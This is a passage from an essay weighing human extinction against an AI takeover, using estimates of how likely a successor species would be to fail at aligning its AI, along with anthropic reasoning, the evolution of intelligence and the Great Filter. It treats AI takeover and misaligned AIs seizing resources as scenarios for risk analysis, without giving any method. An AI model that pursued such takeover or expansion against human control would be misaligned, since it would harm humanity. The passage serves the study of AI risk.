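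How humans failed would also matter. If they lost control after a century of careful work, the most likely explanation would be that the problem is very hard. It would be much less clear that a more patient species would fail if humans lost control because two companies ignored a warning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If development continues anyway and ends in a takeover, this will suggest that humans failed partly because they couldn't act on what many of them already believed.

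If humanity failed to align its AI because rivalry made it rush, that would be some evidence that other species would fail too, since rivalry probably isn't unique to humans. It would raise our estimate of the chance of failure more for another competitive species than for one with a stable world government.

People have raised a similar question about civilisations on other planets. In an online discussion of whether successful civilisations could bargain with failed civilisations' AIs to spare their makers, one participant worried that failures might be very highly correlated, which would leave fewer successful civilisations to do the rescuing. The average failure rate could be the same as if outcomes were independent, but one civilisation's failure would make it more likely that nearly all the others failed too.

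### Which figure to use

If a natural pandemic killed everyone tomorrow, we would learn nothing from it about how hard alignment is. Our estimate of a successor's chance of losing control of its AI would therefore stay the same as before the pandemic, which is 10% in the first example.

Someone looking back at an AI takeover should use a different figure. Suppose some humans survive under the AI's rule and wonder whether it would have been better if a virus had killed everyone first. They know that humanity failed to align its AI, which is evidence that the successor would also have found the problem hard. In the first example, they should put the successor's chance of failure at 66%.

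With the earlier values for r and v, and an AI future worth nothing, extinction's advantage falls from 0.18 if m is 10% to about 0.07 if m is 66%. Extinction would still have been better on these assumptions, but by much less than it seemed before the takeover.

A donor deciding today between pandemic prevention and alignment research should use the first figure rather than the 66%, even though comparing the two disasters involves imagining a takeover. We need m only to work out the value of extinction, which could happen whether alignment is hard or easy. The value of the takeover is u, however likely another species would have been to avoid the same fate. The donor should change the figure only if they learn something new about how hard alignment is.

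Humanity and a successor also can't normally both face the problem of aligning AI, because an AI takeover would prevent a successor from arising. The exception is an AI that kills humanity and then breaks down. Humanity would have failed in that case, so the higher figure would be the right forecast of the successor's odds. If the successor worked out what had happened, it would have an unusually good reason to be careful.

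A related argument is that the kind of disaster we prevent affects which worlds we save. Suppose we don't know whether humans are naturally peaceful, which would make the future wonderful, or violent, which would make it terrible. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. A world war is more likely if people are violent, so preventing one disproportionately saves worlds with terrible futures. In the extreme case, a war ends a civilisation before it can bring about a terrible future.

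An AI takeover is more likely in worlds where alignment is hard, so if humanity had gone extinct in one of those worlds instead, its successor would usually have had poor odds of aligning its own AI. Extinction from an asteroid or a natural virus would happen in worlds of average alignment difficulty. Extinction from an engineered virus would be slight evidence that civilisations handle dangerous technology badly, and therefore that a successor might be reckless with AI, but it wouldn't show whether goals are hard to train into a machine.

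One reader replied that we probably don't need to think much about the argument about saved worlds, because the long-run value of the future depends mostly on very general facts, such as that people tend to seek what makes them happy. That may be a fair reply if people can shape their own future. It is less persuasive here, because a successor that wants to be happy still has to keep control of its AI, and its chance of doing so could vary enormously depending on how hard alignment is.

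### If intelligence evolves easily

If intelligence evolves easily, it may also be easy to build, so r and m could rise together. A reader of Harling's article pointed out that evidence for re-evolution would make AI a more serious risk in two ways. It would make other disasters look less permanent by comparison, and it would suggest that powerful AI is coming sooner. Harling replied that the second effect wouldn't change what we should do about a later species' AI, since we would be extinct and unable to influence it.

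*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence. Evolution worked by blind trial and error, so unless it was extraordinarily lucky, workable designs for intelligence can't be too rare, and engineers who can plan ahead should be able to find one too.

The difficulty is showing that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom describe one possibility in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10^1000 does. As with the hard steps, observers would be asking the question in either case, so our existence may tell us very little about which is true.

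Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten or a thousand people exist, and you know only that you are one of them. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so both results remain equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours the larger group, which makes it 100 times as likely as the smaller one.

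Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption very strongly favours worlds where intelligence is common, because more observers like us would exist there. This doesn't necessarily make r high. Shulman and Bostrom say that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, in which case the universe would have plenty of observers but a second intelligent species on Earth could still be unlikely.

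Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are especially useful evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because our existence didn't require them. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed impressive memory or tool use separately. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This makes it less likely that such abilities were the hard part of evolving intelligence.

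However, all these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and nerve cells could have been the lucky step. That would weaken the connection between r and m, because a successor would inherit nerve cells too and so could evolve easily, while its engineers might struggle to copy what the cells do. The connection is stronger if the hard part was turning an ape's intelligence into a human's, because evolution and engineers would both have to overcome that difficulty.

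Ignoring selection effects can easily produce an absurdly confident answer. One online commenter took the roughly 5.5 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated as the typical time for a chimpanzee-like species to produce a human-like one. On that basis, the commenter put the chance that it wouldn't happen again within a billion years at about one in 10^79, but accepted that the real chance was higher because the model could be wrong.

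In 2012, people were using evolution to argue that human-level AI was possible. Now there is more direct evidence. Portfolio reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The success of AI may also be a sign that intelligence is easy to find, which would raise r. It is weak evidence about animals, though, because today's AI systems learned from human writing, on computers that humans designed, and a chimpanzee's descendants would have neither.

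AI that is easy to build isn't necessarily hard to align. If there is a simple recipe for intelligence, its makers might understand it better than they would understand a huge trained network. But they would probably have less time to study it, and more competitors could follow the recipe. I therefore expect r and m to be positively linked, but not strongly enough to calculate one from the other.

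### The empty sky

Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, but this may not be evidence about how often civilisations survive their AI. Astronomers might be able to see the work of either an aligned AI or a misaligned one, since extra energy and materials would be useful for almost any goal, and either could build enormous power stations around stars or send spacecraft to other galaxies to get them. If both kinds are equally likely to do this, finding no sign of either doesn't change the odds that a civilisation's AI is aligned rather than misaligned.

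The absence of visible expansion could be evidence for either aligned civilisations or misaligned AIs if we knew that they behaved differently. Suppose 95% of misaligned AIs expand visibly, but only 70% of aligned civilisations do, because some prefer to leave nature alone. An aligned civilisation would then be six times as likely as a misaligned AI to show no visible expansion. If aligned civilisations were the more likely to expand, the same evidence would favour misaligned AIs. Nobody has observed either kind, so we have no good way to tell which is more likely to expand.

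The usual explanations for the silence are also more relevant to r than to m. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the "Great Filter", whatever combination of barriers prevents alien life from spreading and becoming visible. If the barrier is that intelligence rarely evolves, r is probably low. If civilisations usually destroy themselves before they can leave their planets, a successor could easily destroy itself before it builds superhuman AI, so r is probably low in that case too.

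The self-indication assumption makes the second kind of barrier look more likely, because that kind of barrier allows more civilisations like ours to exist, but we can't infer from the assumption what destroys them.
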